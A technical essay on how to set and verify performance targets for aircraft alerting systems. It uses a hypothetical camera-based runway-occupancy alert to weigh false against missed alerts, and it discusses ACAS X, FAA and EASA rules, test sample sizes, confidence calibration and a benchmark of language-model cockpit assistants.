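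Kochenderfer and colleagues describe calculating the table from an explicit model instead of training on labelled examples, although a computing centre's description of the system, MGHPCC's *ACAS X*, says that it uses machine learning. With an explicit model, engineers can trace an odd command back to a penalty or an assumption about motion, which would be harder with the runway function's network.

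### The assumed pilot

Every threshold that allows time for escape includes an assumption about how pilots respond. TCAS assumes that they take five seconds to react and then change vertical speed with an acceleration of a quarter of normal gravity. A simplified version of ACAS X that assumed a fixed five-second delay gave no alert when less than five seconds remained, because under that assumption a pilot could not respond in time.

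Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer tested how irregular pilot responses affect the risk of a near collision. They optimised one table for pilots who always took five seconds to respond, and another for pilots who had a one-in-six chance of responding each second, which also gives an average of five seconds. In simulations where pilots' delays varied, the probability of a near collision with the fixed-delay table was 142% higher than when pilots always took five seconds, and about twice as high as with the table designed for variation.

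With perfectly regular pilots, the two tables were almost equally safe, and the one designed for variation alerted only slightly more often, in 12.9% of encounters instead of 11.5%.

In service, many pilots do not respond as assumed in the model. Londner and Moss (2017), in *A Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to TCAS Resolution Advisories*, studied 80,955 US encounters in which the first command was to climb or descend. They counted a pilot as complying if the aircraft reached 400 feet per minute in the right direction within 15 seconds. By this lenient standard, 56% complied. The figure fell to 29% when the command was to reverse vertical direction, and to 7% when such a command came on a parallel approach.

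Many of these alerts occurred when the aircraft were safely separated, so failing to comply often did no harm. But when Londner and Moss simulated dangerous encounters, they estimated a lower collision risk if they used the average pilot response than if they used the response expected in each encounter. Pilots were least likely to comply in many of the encounters where complying mattered most.

For the runway function, an average compliance of 90% would likewise be misleading if pilots nearly always went around from 800 feet but often continued from 100 feet, where the danger is greater. Designers should therefore multiply sensitivity by compliance for each kind of situation before adding up the results.

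Response times also differ between alerts. Darby (2012), writing for the Flight Safety Foundation, reported that crews most often responded to terrain warnings in two seconds, whatever the type of warning. A designer who assumed a two-second response for the runway function could set a later, stricter threshold, but crews who took longer to respond might get the alert too late.

None of these response models accounts for earlier false positives. Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer's simulated pilots are as likely to respond after a hundred needless alerts as after none. Holland and colleagues tried to protect pilots' trust by reducing reversals and other confusing commands, but they did not model how trust or compliance would change over time.

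### Alternatives to a single threshold

Designers can sometimes reduce false positives without simply raising the threshold. Each method has its own cost.

**Better sensors** improve the curve itself. When Carpenter and Kuchar added altitude information to their parallel-approach system, unnecessary alerts fell by almost 40% and the collision rate stayed the same. The runway function could combine its camera with a receiver for position signals from airport vehicles and aircraft. Suppose the receiver detects 95% of occupied runways, has a false positive rate of 1%, and makes its errors independently of the camera. If the function alerts only when both detect something, its false positive rate falls to 0.001% and its sensitivity to 94%. Raising the camera's threshold to reach the same false positive rate would reduce sensitivity to 87.5%. But the combined system costs more to build and maintain,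 and will always miss a vehicle without a working transmitter.

**Graded alerts** use a low threshold for a caution and a higher one for a warning. If cautions had a false positive rate of 1% and warnings had a rate of 0.01%, a pilot would get about four false cautions a year but fewer than two false warnings in her career. The cautions could prompt her to check the runway early. But they would interrupt her ten times as often as the original function did, and she might learn to dismiss them. Wickens and Colcombe found no general benefit from an intermediate alert level, though how a system displays the levels may affect the result.

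**Persistence** means alerting only when the evidence lasts for a set time, such as one second. This removes brief errors caused by a reflection or a noisy image. It does little about a shadow that appears in every image, because errors in successive camera frames are often related. It also delays every correct alert, including those that come with only a few seconds to spare. ACAS X instead delays an alert only when the expected benefit of better information exceeds the harm of losing time.

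**Inhibition** switches alerts off in conditions where most of them would be false. The aviation magazine AIN (2006) reported that basic ground proximity systems had to turn off their detection logic for landing to avoid unwarranted warnings, so they could not warn pilots that the aircraft was too low during that phase. Later systems had stored maps, which let them give warnings almost down to the runway threshold.

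Suppose that low sun affects 5% of approaches but causes 80% of the runway function's false positives. Switching the function off on those approaches would cut false positives from about 100 to 20 per 100,000 approaches, and about 1 alert in 22 would be right. Sensitivity over all approaches would fall from 99% to 94% if occupied runways were as common in low sun as at other times. The extra misses would all occur when glare also makes the runway harder for the crew to see. The crew would need to know that the function was off, or they might take the absence of an alert to mean that the runway was clear.

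## Writing performance targets for false and missed alerts

When designers set the runway function's threshold, they choose the mix of false and missed alerts that an airline gets when it buys the system. A written performance target specifies the acceptable mix in numbers before anyone tests the system.

### The argument for stating limits

The case for explicit targets has four premises:

1. For a given detector, fewer false positives mean more missed alerts, and the reverse.
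2. Whoever sets the alert threshold therefore decides how many of each error crews will face.
3. Unless someone states limits on both errors, nobody else can see that decision or test it.
4. A hidden decision tends to favour more alerts, because people can blame a designer more easily for a missed alert than for a false one.

If these are true, anyone who specifies or approves an alerting system should state limits on both errors.

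The first premise applies only while the detector stays the same. ACAS X gave fewer alerts than TCAS with less collision risk because its engineers had improved the whole system. But a better detector still needs a threshold, so once the improvements run out, designers must again trade false alerts against missed ones. The premise also leaves out timing, and a function that waits until the last few seconds can score well on both errors if nobody has specified how early an alert must come.

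In a machine-learning system, the choice in the second premise may not be deliberate. The people who label the training images influence it when they decide whether a van at the runway's edge counts as an obstruction. Retraining the network but keeping the old threshold may also change both error rates, because the new network can score the same images differently. This makes the premise less accurate, but it strengthens the case for targets, because they apply however the error rates came about.

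An outsider with enough test data can measure a system's false-alert and missed-alert rates but, without a target set in advance, has no agreed basis for calling them acceptable. Carpenter and Kuchar knew that their parallel-approach system had fallen short only because they had set a target accident rate beforehand.

The fourth premise has the weakest support. In Mumaw's experience, certification reviews of alerting systems depend heavily on the opinions of pilots and other experts, who give a lot of credit just for having an alert. An extra alert therefore helps a designer at the review, before its false positives appear in service. Accidents can also lead manufacturers to add warnings. In 2011, after a 2005 accident, Boeing added a light to the 737's cabin altitude warning to help crews distinguish it from the take-off configuration warning.

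However, the premise has counterexamples. Early 737s had no low-airspeed alert, and Auto GCAS's developers ranked avoiding interference above preventing collisions. The premise remains a plausible guess until someone compares the thresholds that designers choose with and without stated limits.

The case for limits holds even if designers tend to give too few alerts, because limits on both false positives and missed alerts would expose that too. A limit on false positives alone would make the problem worse. In the earlier bell-curve example, a designer told only to keep the false positive rate to 0.001% could do so by missing one occupied runway in eight.

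### A duty to minimise

The US rule on cockpit alerts in transport aircraft, section 25.1322, sets no numerical limit on false or missed alerts. The current text, in the FAA's *14 CFR 25.1322 amendment 131* (2022), took effect in January 2011. It requires designers to minimise the effects of false and nuisance alerts and, in particular, to prevent any alert that is "inappropriate or unnecessary".

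EASA and the aircraft maker Cessna doubted that designers could fully prevent such alerts. The FAA replied that it wanted preventive features to be part of the design process, which is a weaker demand than "prevent" suggests. The General Aviation Manufacturers Association feared that "minimize" would become a standard that kept changing. The FAA confirmed that it would expect manufacturers to keep up with best practice as technology improved.

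The FAA also promised guidance on how to comply. The resulting circular, which the FAA lists as active, advises designers to avoid false and nuisance alerts "as much as possible" while still alerting reliably. Its section on minimising the effects of these alerts mostly repeats the rule, but adds that pulling a circuit breaker should not be the crew's main way to silence a false alert.

The FAA suggests gathering evidence through a combination of analysis, laboratory tests, simulation and flight tests, with pilots of varied backgrounds. The evaluation should ensure that the alerting system "does not issue nuisance alerts". Few useful detectors could avoid nuisance alerts entirely, so an evaluator has to decide how many are too many. Two evaluators could reach opposite decisions about the same runway function, and the manufacturer would have no way to predict either decision.

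### Numbers for failures

Another rule, section 25.1309, covers aircraft systems in general and requires failures with worse effects to be rarer. The revised rule, in the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), mostly uses terms such as "remote" and "extremely improbable". The accompanying guidance, the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), gives figures for these terms.

| Severity of the failure's effects | Example of an effect | Average frequency allowed, at most |
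|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slight increase in crew workload | About 1 in 1,000 flight hours |
| Major | Significant increase in workload | About 1 in 100,000 flight hours |
| Hazardous | Workload so high that the crew may not perform reliably | About 1 in 10 million flight hours |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion flight hours |

The FAA describes these figures as aids to engineering judgement. Manufacturers don't have to show by calculation that a design meets the figure for minor failures. For other failures, meeting the figure provides "some, but not necessarily sufficient, evidence" of compliance. The rule also forbids designs in which a single failure could cause a catastrophe, so a low calculated probability isn't enough.

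An analyst could apply the table to every false positive from the runway function. With two-hour flights, the assumed rate is one false positive in 2,000 flight hours. If a needless go-around counts as a minor effect, the function passes, even though 101 of every 102 alerts are wrong. If it counts as major, the function would have to produce one-fiftieth as many false positives, and about a third of its alerts would then be right. The result depends on whether the analyst considers a go-around a slight or a significant increase in workload.

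The table applies to failures, so it would not cover false positives such as the shadow alert. The FAA deals with errors in requirements and design largely through development assurance, a set of systematic checks on how engineers specify, build and verify a system. The rule requires equipment to perform as intended in the conditions the aircraft will meet, which would include low sun, but it gives no rate for this.

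An hourly limit is even less suitable for missed alerts. At the assumed rates, a crew approaches an occupied runway about once in 200,000 flight hours, so a function that never alerted would satisfy a limit of one missed alert per 100,000 flight hours. The limit has to apply to the share of approaches to occupied runways for which the function fails to alert.

The text of the revised rule includes one numerical limit. When two failures together would cause a catastrophe and one of them could stay hidden for more than one flight, the probabilities of the hidden failures must add up to no more than 1 in 1,000. The FAA tightened this part of the rule partly because weak standards for hidden failures had contributed to accidents and incidents.

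A vehicle on the runway is not a failure of the aircraft, so this limit probably wouldn't apply to the runway function. But a camera that failed without any indication would create a similar danger, because the crew would take the lack of an alert to mean the runway was clear.

### Limits in satellite navigation

The requirements for satellite navigation come much closer to a complete target. A receiver calculates its position from its distances to several satellites, so an undetected error in one distance can make the display show the aircraft in the wrong place. The requirements appear in *M.C. for Am. to CAR ANS Part 6* (2019), a Philippine circular based on the standards of ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation.

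The circular limits the probability of a major service failure of GPS, the American satellite system, to 1 in 100,000 per hour. It defines such a failure as an error in the distance to a satellite that exceeds 4.42 times a stated bound without an alert reaching the receiver's antenna within 10 seconds. A single sentence in the circular specifies the event, the time allowed for the alert, where the alert must arrive, the unit of exposure and the limit.

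The figure of 4.42 comes from the bell curve, where about one value in 100,000 lies more than 4.42 standard deviations from the centre. The standard deviation used for the bound is chosen so that a bell curve of that width covers the actual errors, according to Inside GNSS's *What commitments have the various constellation providers made to GNSS users*.

The circular also limits false alerts, though less directly. The chance that an unscheduled interruption removes the signal from one of the 24 standard satellite positions must not exceed 2 in 10,000 per hour. A false alert that took a healthy satellite out of use would presumably count as an interruption, but so would a real breakdown, so the limit doesn't show how many false alerts occur.

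The Philippine aviation authority, CAAP (2020), also sets requirements for the satellite signals that assume a receiver that never fails. This separates the satellite operator's responsibility from the receiver manufacturer's. A buyer of the runway function could likewise set one limit for the camera and software and another for the complete system, including the cockpit loudspeaker. CAAP adds further requirements for certain landings in very poor visibility, so the target depends on what the aircraft is doing.

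An hourly limit on missed alerts makes sense for GPS because its operator can influence both how often satellites malfunction and how quickly users find out. But the maker of the runway function cannot control how often vehicles stray onto runways.

Windshear, terrain and collision alerts have their own FAA standards and guidance in addition to the general rule. Another approach is to require a new system to do better than an existing one, as the ACAS X engineers did when they measured their system against TCAS. A comparative target avoids having to agree on an acceptable absolute rate. But this approach only makes sense if the older system was acceptable, and it can't be used when there is no suitable system for comparison.

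### A budget for false positives

Where there is no accepted limit, an airline or aircraft manufacturer can start from the number of false positives it is willing to let each pilot experience, for example one a year from all the alert functions in the cockpit combined. Any such figure currently depends on judgement, because Rein and colleagues could not derive a minimum standard for false positives from the experiments they pooled.

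If ten functions share the allowance equally, each may give a pilot 0.1 false positives a year. For a pilot who flies 400 approaches a year, that is 2.5 per 10,000 approaches. The runway function's assumed rate of 10 per 10,000 is four times its share.

Even if the function met this limit and kept its 99% sensitivity, pilots would rarely hear a false alert, but only about 4% of the alerts they heard would be correct. A limit on how often false alerts occur is therefore different from a limit on predictive value, and either can be stricter. The next table assumes 99% sensitivity throughout.

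| How often the danger occurs | Alerts that are right at 2.5 false positives per 10,000 approaches | False positives allowed per 10,000 approaches if half of alerts must be right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 approaches | 0.4% | 0.01 |
| 1 in 100,000 (runway example) | 4% | 0.1 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 28% | 1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 80% | 10 |

For the runway function, requiring half of alerts to be correct would be 25 times stricter than the budget. For a danger that occurs on one approach in 1,000, the same requirement would be looser than the budget, and a function that barely met the requirement would use 40% of the pilot's yearly allowance by itself.

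The frequency limit is better for a contract because it depends much less on how often runways are occupied. A supplier cannot guarantee a predictive value for airports where it does not know that rate. The airline still needs the predictive value, calculated for the airports it flies to, so that pilots can judge how much an alert should change their minds.

Equal shares are easy to calculate but hard to justify. In the bell-curve example, raising the runway function's threshold to meet the budget would lower its sensitivity from 99% to about 97%. Restoring the original threshold would detect one more occupied runway for roughly every 4,500 extra false positives. If another function could prevent an equally serious accident with only 500 extra false positives, that function should get the larger share.

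An airline that adopts this budget also takes a position on how bad a missed alert is compared with a false one, even if it never discussed the question. Under the cost rule, a setting that gives 2.5 false positives per 10,000 approaches is best for this detector only if a missed alert is about 1,500 times as bad as a false one. If it were 10,000 times as bad, the best setting would give more than three times as many false positives as the budget allows.

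Someone also has to manage the false-alert budget for the whole aircraft, because each supplier sees only its own function. A hazard list from NLR, the Dutch aerospace research centre, includes the risk that a growing number of cautions and warnings could overwhelm crews at critical moments. If the cockpit gained another ten functions, each share would halve to 1.25 per 10,000 approaches, and existing functions that had met their limits would exceed the new ones. The manager would have to decide how to count several false alerts with one cause, such as those set off by a single bad sensor on the Lion Air 737 MAX. Counting them as one event would leave out the confusion caused by hearing them together.

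### A complete requirement

"The system shall be highly accurate" is a poor requirement because a runway function that never gave an alert could meet it. A complete target defines the event and the unit of exposure, limits false positives and misses separately, and states the time to alert, the operating conditions and the statistical confidence. For the runway function, it might read as follows, with invented figures:

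1. **Event.** The runway is occupied if an aircraft, vehicle or person would still be on it at touchdown if the crew did not go around.
2. **Missed alerts.** The function shall alert in time on at least 97% of approaches to an occupied runway.
3. **False positives.** The function shall alert on no more than 2.5 of every 10,000 approaches to a runway that is not occupied. Repeated alerts on one approach count once.
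4. **Time to alert.** An alert is in time if the crew hear it at least 10 seconds before the expected touchdown. If something enters the runway later than that, the function shall alert within one second, and testers shall report these cases separately.
5. **Operating conditions.** The limits apply by day and night, on wet and dry runways, at the listed airports, when visibility is at least 3 kilometres. The function shall meet them separately when the sun is less than 10 degrees above the horizon.
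6. **Confidence.** The supplier shall show with 95% confidence that the function meets each limit.

The second and third clauses measure exposure in approaches, so the length of an airline's flights does not affect the result.

The fourth clause covers hazards that appear too late for a single time limit to work well. If a van drives onto the runway five seconds before touchdown, no detector can give ten seconds' warning. Counting this as an ordinary miss would penalise the supplier for something it could not prevent, but excluding it would leave the supplier no reason to make the detector respond quickly in such cases.

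The separate limit for low sun is needed because a function can have a low false-positive rate on average but a high one in low sun. If low sun caused 80% of false positives on 5% of approaches, as in the earlier example, a function that averaged 2.5 false positives per 10,000 approaches would produce one in every 250 approaches in low sun.

The confidence clause means a good test result isn't enough if it could easily be due to luck. A function that gave no false positives in 100 test approaches might still have a false-positive rate many times the limit. The number of approaches needed depends on the limit and the confidence required, and can be very large.

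A buyer might also ask for results at several thresholds. If the function narrowly failed the limit on false positives, the buyer could then see whether a small change in the threshold would fix the problem and how many extra misses it would cause.

### Objections to numerical limits

One objection to performance targets is that suppliers will design to meet them rather than to improve safety. A supplier could test mainly at airports with no awkward shadows, delay alerts until most aircraft had left the runway, or define "occupied" narrowly enough to exclude difficult cases. Each of these depends on a gap in the target, such as missing operating conditions or a loose definition of the event. A complete target makes them harder, especially if someone other than the supplier chooses the test approaches.

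A fixed numerical target can't stop a supplier from losing interest once the function passes, and it stays the same until someone revises it. The duty to minimise in section 25.1322 becomes stricter as technology improves. Regulators can use both, with a number as the minimum standard and a continuing duty to do better where that is practical. The FAA already combines the two kinds of requirement in section 25.1309, which requires manufacturers to meet design rules as well as probabilities.

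Another objection is that what counts as a nuisance depends on context. An alert about the aircraft ahead may irritate a crew who can see it turning off but be welcome to a crew in haze. Airbus made a similar point about the FAA's colour rules, noting that some system failures need an immediate response only in certain operations. Differing definitions of an unnecessary alert probably also explain much of the difference between the counts in the air traffic control studies.

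The requirement above avoids most of this by defining the event physically. Analysts can usually tell from recordings whether the runway would have been clear at touchdown, without knowing how the crew felt. After a go-around, they have to estimate this from how the other aircraft or vehicle was moving, so some cases will remain doubtful. The definition also does not account for what the crew already knew, so an alert about an aircraft they had been watching for a minute would count as correct even if it only distracted them. Testers should therefore collect pilots' ratings as well and report them separately. The Auto GCAS developers went further by basing their nuisance limit on pilots' judgements.

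The most serious objection to a numerical limit is that it could keep a life-saving system out of service. Hobbs and colleagues consider verification, certification and related checks the largest barriers to using autonomous control where safety is critical. In 2016, Auto GCAS saved an unconscious F-16 pilot who would probably have died if his air force had delayed the system while it debated an acceptable rate of false recoveries.

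If the runway function exceeds a limit on false alerts, the number of correct alerts lost depends on whether a regulator rejects the function or the designers adjust it. Of 10 million approaches, 100 would be to an occupied runway. At its original threshold, the function would alert in time on 99 of them and give about 10,000 false alerts. If a regulator rejected it, crews would get no alert from it on any of the 100. If the designers raised the threshold to meet the limit, it would alert in time on about 97 and give about 2,500 false alerts, which is two fewer correct alerts and 7,500 fewer false ones than at the original threshold.

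The objection is stronger when no threshold gives both an acceptable false positive rate and a useful sensitivity. This could happen if shadows scored as high as real aircraft. The regulator could then approve the function only for conditions in which it met the limits, accept a higher false positive rate for a fixed trial period, or refuse approval. Refusal may be right if frequent false positives would make crews slower to respond to other, better alerts, but the regulator should have to estimate that harm and compare it with the accidents the function would prevent.

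Auto GCAS suggests that a system can save lives under strict nuisance limits, since its developers set such limits early and it still entered service. But the example is biased, because a useful system that failed such limits would never have entered service, and nobody would have counted the pilots it could have saved.

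## Showing that a machine-learning component meets its targets

Under the example requirement, the supplier must show with 95% confidence that the runway function alerts in time on at least 97% of approaches to an occupied runway, and alerts on no more than 2.5 of every 10,000 approaches to a clear one. Much of the evidence for conventional avionics software would come from checking the code against written requirements, but most of the evidence for a trained network has to come from test results. Measuring missed alerts in ordinary service would take far more flying than any supplier could arrange.

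### Why checking the code is not enough

Engineers normally break the requirements for an aircraft into requirements for each system, and then for each piece of software. They explain how the requirements at each level satisfy those above, and they test the finished code against its requirements. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) explains that training breaks this link between requirements and code. A network may contain thousands of numerical weights, and none of them corresponds to a requirement such as "do not alert on shadows". Testing every line of the software would show only that the computer does the arithmetic correctly.

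The FAA treats the trained model separately from the hardware and software that run it, because conventional methods still suit the hardware and software but the model needs other evidence. Engineers usually analyse failures by listing the ways a component can go wrong and tracing the effects of each, but the FAA warns that they may not be able to identify a network's abnormal behaviour in advance.

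The FAA and NASA have explored an alternative based on three properties. "Intent" means that the specified behaviour is what people want. "Correctness" means that the system behaves as specified in foreseeable conditions. "Innocuity" means that anything the system does beyond its specification causes no unacceptable harm. The FAA considers innocuity the hardest to show for AI. For example, no requirement would prompt anyone to test for the shadow alert, because nobody specified a response to shadows.

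Luettig, Akhiat and Daw (2024), in *ML meets aerospace*, tried this approach and EASA's on a network that identifies lights wired into an aircraft. They showed that they had followed EASA's development process and met its key objectives. But when they wrote the safety case as an argument about the three properties, they found several ways the argument could fail. So a supplier could apparently follow an approved process and still have gaps in its evidence.

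### Defining where the function works

Test results support claims only about conditions like those in the tests. The supplier therefore has to define the component's operational design domain and show that its test data represent that domain. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) finds that EASA's framework gives developers only limited guidance on doing this.

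For the runway function, the operating conditions in the example requirement already supply much of the definition. Their list of airports is very important. If testers checked 40 airports chosen at random and found no troublesome shadows, up to 7% of all airports could still have one. But if the function may operate only at listed airports, the testers can visit every one at sunrise and sunset.

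Testers can't test every combination of conditions thoroughly. Twenty airports, four kinds of light, two runway surfaces and two bands of visibility make 320 combinations. If testers spread 12,000 approaches evenly, each combination gets about 38. Even with no false positives in 38 approaches, the true rate could be nearly 8%. The supplier therefore has to argue that the function will behave similarly in neighbouring combinations. That seems reasonable for wet runways at two similar airports, but low sun on a wet runway could cause reflections that neither condition causes alone.

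The test data must also be independent of the training data. A camera records nearly identical images from one moment to the next, so if developers split the images from one approach between the training and test sets, they test the network on near-copies of its training images. They should put all the images from a flight, and preferably from a whole day, in the same set. If they correct the errors that a test reveals and then retest the function on the same flights, a pass shows little about how it will perform on new ones.

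Labels need checking as well. A component operating at the limit would produce an average of three false positives in 12,000 approaches to a clear runway. If the people labelling the recordings misjudged one approach in 1,000, they would make 12 mistakes, which could easily make the result unreliable.

The function must also be restricted to its defined domain. The aircraft can calculate the height of the sun from its position and the time, and switch the function off when the sun is too low. Detecting fresh paint on the runway or a dirty lens would be much harder. To detect unfamiliar inputs, Luettig and colleagues' lighting system uses a second network that compresses each set of measurements and then tries to reconstruct it. If the reconstruction is poor, the system does not classify the input. A similar check might catch a dirty lens but miss the hangar's shadow, because a shadow on a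 runway can look ordinary. The supplier would also need to measure the check's own error rates.

### How many approaches are enough

If a function gives a false positive on a fraction *f* of safe approaches, the chance that it gives none in *n* independent safe approaches is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. If a test of *n* such approaches produces no false positives, the 95% upper confidence limit on *f* is the value that makes this chance 5%, which is close to 3/*n* when *n* is large.

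To show a rate of at most 2.5 per 10,000, the supplier therefore needs about 12,000 approaches without a false positive. The same calculation applies to missed alerts, with occupied runways in place of safe approaches. In the next table, an imaginary fleet of 50 airliners records 200 approaches a day, and the runway is occupied on one approach in 100,000, as before.

| Claim, at 95% confidence | Cases needed without an error | Time for the fleet to record them |
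|---|---|---|
| At most 2.5 false positives per 10,000 approaches | 12,000 safe approaches | 2 months |
| At most 1 per 100,000 | 300,000 safe approaches | 4 years |
| At least 97% sensitivity | About 100 occupied runways | About 140 years |
| At least 99% sensitivity | About 300 occupied runways | About 410 years |

The last row represents 30 million ordinary approaches. No supplier could wait for that many, so most of the evidence on missed alerts has to come from hazards created for testing.

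A test that allows no false positives can also reject a good product. A function whose actual false positive rate was half the limit would have only a 22% chance of completing 12,000 approaches without one. If the test were extended to 78,000 approaches and allowed up to 12 false positives, the same function would pass about 80% of the time, and a function right at the limit would still pass only 5% of the time.

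The supplier has to fix this plan in advance. One false positive in 19,000 approaches is as convincing as none in 12,000, so a supplier who got one in the first 12,000 might be tempted to fly another 7,000 and hope for no more false positives. Allowing this second chance raises the probability of passing a function whose true false-positive rate is right at the limit from 5% to nearly 8%.

The example requirement sets the same limits separately for low sun, so another 12,000 low-sun approaches are needed. If low sun affects 5% of flights, the fleet would have to record 240,000 ordinary approaches to collect them, which would take more than three years. Scheduling test flights around sunrise and sunset would be much quicker.

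All of these figures assume that the approaches are independent. Twenty landings on the same runway in one afternoon have the same light, the same buildings and probably the same parked vehicles. If the results within each group of twenty had a correlation of 0.5, 12,000 approaches would provide about as much information as 1,100 independent ones. The supplier could then claim only that the false positive rate was below about 26 per 10,000, which is ten times the limit.

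Combining two sensors doesn't avoid the problem. If a camera and a radio receiver each complete 300 approaches without a false positive, the supplier could claim a false-positive rate of at most 1% for each. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on at most one approach in 10,000. But 300 approaches without a joint error show only that joint errors occur on fewer than 1% of approaches. To claim one in 10,000, the supplier needs either a good reason to believe the errors are independent or 30,000 approaches without a joint error.

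### Simulation and staged tests

Testers can stage dangers that almost never occur. For example, they can park a van on a closed runway and fly towards it ten times a day for ten days. If the function detected the van on all 100 approaches, testers could be 95% confident that its sensitivity was at least 97%, but only for approaches like those they staged. Tests with the same white van in good weather would show little about how well the function detects a grey van in haze.

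The mix of dangers can decide whether the function passes. In an invented example, the function detects 99.5% of aircraft on the runway but only 80% of people on foot. If aircraft account for 90% of real cases, the overall sensitivity is 97.6%, just above the limit. If half of the staged tests use people, the measured sensitivity is about 90%, and the function fails. The supplier should therefore report each kind of danger separately and use incident records to estimate how common each one is. A buyer might reasonably want a separate limit for people on foot, since a good average can hide poor detection of them.

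Simulation allows many more variations. Engineers can move the van, change its colour, make it enter the runway five seconds before touchdown, or thicken the fog, all without endangering anyone. A computer could also run millions of approaches to estimate sensitivity very precisely, but the estimate would be that precise only for the simulated world. If the simulated fog is unrealistic, more runs will not reveal the mistake.

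Simulation is weakest at estimating false positives, because the simulated airport contains only the clutter that its engineers thought to include. If they never considered a hangar's shadow, they would probably leave it out. The ACAS X designers similarly omitted parallel approaches from their motion model.

Given these limits, it seems sensible to draw most of the evidence on false positives from recorded approaches on ordinary flights. Staged tests and simulation can provide the dangerous situations, provided that engineers reproduce some real approaches in the simulator and check that the network scores the real and simulated versions similarly. The ACAS X developers divided their tests in a similar way.

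Test results for a network may no longer hold after it is retrained. The FAA distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed in service, from "learning" AI, which continues to change. It expects designers to assure each new version of a learned system. Engineers can do this faster by replaying thousands of recorded approaches through the new network instead of flying them again. But if they judge every version on the same recordings, they will gradually select networks that suit those recordings, so they need to keep adding recordings of new flights.

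### Errors per image and errors per approach

A camera that takes ten images a second records 600 in the last minute of an approach. If the network wrongly detects an aircraft in only one image in 10,000, its errors sound rare. But if a single detection sets off the alert and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false positive during the approach is:

**1 − (1 − 1/10,000)⁶⁰⁰ = 5.8%**

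A pilot who flies 400 approaches a year would hear about 23 false alerts a year. If errors were independent, the network could make no more than about one error in 2.4 million images to meet the limit of 2.5 false alerts per 10,000 approaches.

Suppliers can make a test look larger by counting images instead of approaches. At 600 images per approach, a million images come from only about 1,670 approaches. Even if the system produces no false positives in that test, its true rate could still be 18 per 10,000 approaches, seven times the limit.

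One way to reduce false positives is to require several detections in a row. If errors are independent, requiring two consecutive detections would cut false positives from 5.8% of approaches to about one approach in 170,000.

But consecutive images are very similar, so whatever causes an error in one will often cause an error in the next. Suppose the network still makes one error in 10,000 images, but after each error the next image has a 90% chance of another. The errors now come in bursts, so fewer approaches contain an error. The next table compares the two cases.

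| Detections required in a row | False positives with independent errors | False positives with errors in bursts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.8% of approaches | 0.6% |
| 2 | 0.0006% | 0.5% |
| 5 | Practically none | 0.4% |
| 10 | Practically none | 0.2% |

When errors come in bursts, requiring five detections in a row removes only about a third of the false positives. Meeting the limit would take more than 30 in a row, or about three seconds. An airliner travels more than 200 metres in that time, and the function would also have to recognise a real vehicle in every one of those images before giving a warning. A shadow that looks like an aircraft throughout the approach would still cause an alert.

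The supplier can't calculate the false positive rate per approach from the rate per image unless it knows how errors cluster. It is simpler and safer to run the complete function, including any rule about consecutive images, on whole approaches and count the alerts.

### What a confidence score means

Many networks attach a score between 0 and 1 to each answer. The network that classifies lights in Luettig and colleagues' system uses softmax, a common final step that makes the scores for all possible answers positive and adjusts them to add up to one. Softmax alone does not make these scores accurate probabilities, so a network can give a score of 0.99 to answers that are right only 80% of the time.

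To check the scores, testers group answers that have similar scores and count how many in each group are right. If about 90% of the answers scored near 0.9 are right, and the other groups match in the same way, engineers call the scores calibrated. Testers need enough cases in each group to judge this. For the runway function, they would particularly need images of clear runways with high scores, which are rare if the network works well.

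A successful check holds only for data like those used in it. Suppose that half of the test images showed an occupied runway, and that 99% of the images scored at 0.99 were among them. At the base rate assumed for service, the same score means only about a 1 in 1,000 chance that the runway is occupied. That could still justify an alert under the earlier cost rule, which has a threshold of about 1 in 10,000, but a display showing the crew "99%" would be badly wrong.

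Engineers can correct for a known change in the base rate, but a change in what the camera sees is harder to correct for. If low sun made clear runways produce that score 20 times as often, with no change for occupied runways, the chance that the runway was occupied would drop to about 1 in 20,000. The cost rule would no longer support an alert, even though the score was still 0.99. Testers would discover this only if they checked low sun separately. An average over all conditions could look fine because scores that were slightly too low at noon offset scores that were much too high at sunset.

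### Testing assistants that use language

An assistant based on a large language model, which generates text and can operate software tools, needs a different kind of test. *AeroCopilotBench* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests such models in a simulated cockpit, where they read instruments and set switches during emergencies while an imagined human pilot flies the aircraft. Its 73 tasks come from the handbooks of two light aircraft, the single-engine Cessna 172S and the twin-engine Piper PA-44-180, and include engine fires, electrical failures and landing gear that will not extend.

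The researchers ran 12 models three times on each task. A run succeeded only if the model achieved every goal without ever breaking a safety rule. The best model, GPT-5.6-sol, succeeded in 72.6% of runs and passed 53.4% of the tasks in all three runs. The worst model succeeded in 12.3% of runs.

If the model's successes had been independent and equally likely on every task, it would have passed all three runs on only about 38% of tasks. It passed all three on a larger share, which means that its failures clustered on certain tasks. Repeating a task three times therefore provides less evidence than trying three different tasks. The models were still inconsistent, with 31% of all combinations of model and task producing both successes and failures.

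In two-thirds of the failures, the model achieved the critical goals but left something else undone. Some failures were more worrying for anyone designing alerts. In one electrical fire, qwen3.7-max read the fire warning but described it in its written reasoning as "likely a latched warning from the event", meaning an indication left over after the fire had gone out. The fire was still burning, so the warning was correct.

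Several models also gave similar mistaken reasons for departing from the handbook, which made sense as general aviation knowledge but were wrong for the particular aircraft. On the 20 tasks in the groups where this happened most, GPT-5.6-sol succeeded in 40% of runs, compared with 80% on comparison tasks. Because the models made similar mistakes, adding a second model to check the first would give less protection than two independent opinions.

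The models had no handbook text and no tool for looking up checklists, so they had to rely on their training and the simulated instruments. A product with the right checklist might do much better, but the experiment didn't measure how much better. The handbooks are public, and Yuan and colleagues could not rule out that some models had been trained on them.

AeroCopilotBench does not measure false alerts. Every task starts with a real problem, and the researchers checked that a program that did nothing would score zero. The test contains no normal flights, so an assistant that announced an engine fire on every normal flight would lose no marks. To show that an assistant gives a false warning on no more than one flight in 1,000, its developers would need about 3,000 uneventful flights with no false warnings. They would have to vary the weather, the radio traffic and the crew's questions, since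 any of these might prompt an unnecessary warning.

### What EASA proposes

European and American regulators are still working out what evidence they will accept. In a September paper for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific, EASA (2026) summarised its approach, which sorts AI systems by how they share work with people:

| Level | What the system does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information without dealing directly with a user or being linked to decisions |
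| 1 | Assists people with information or decisions |
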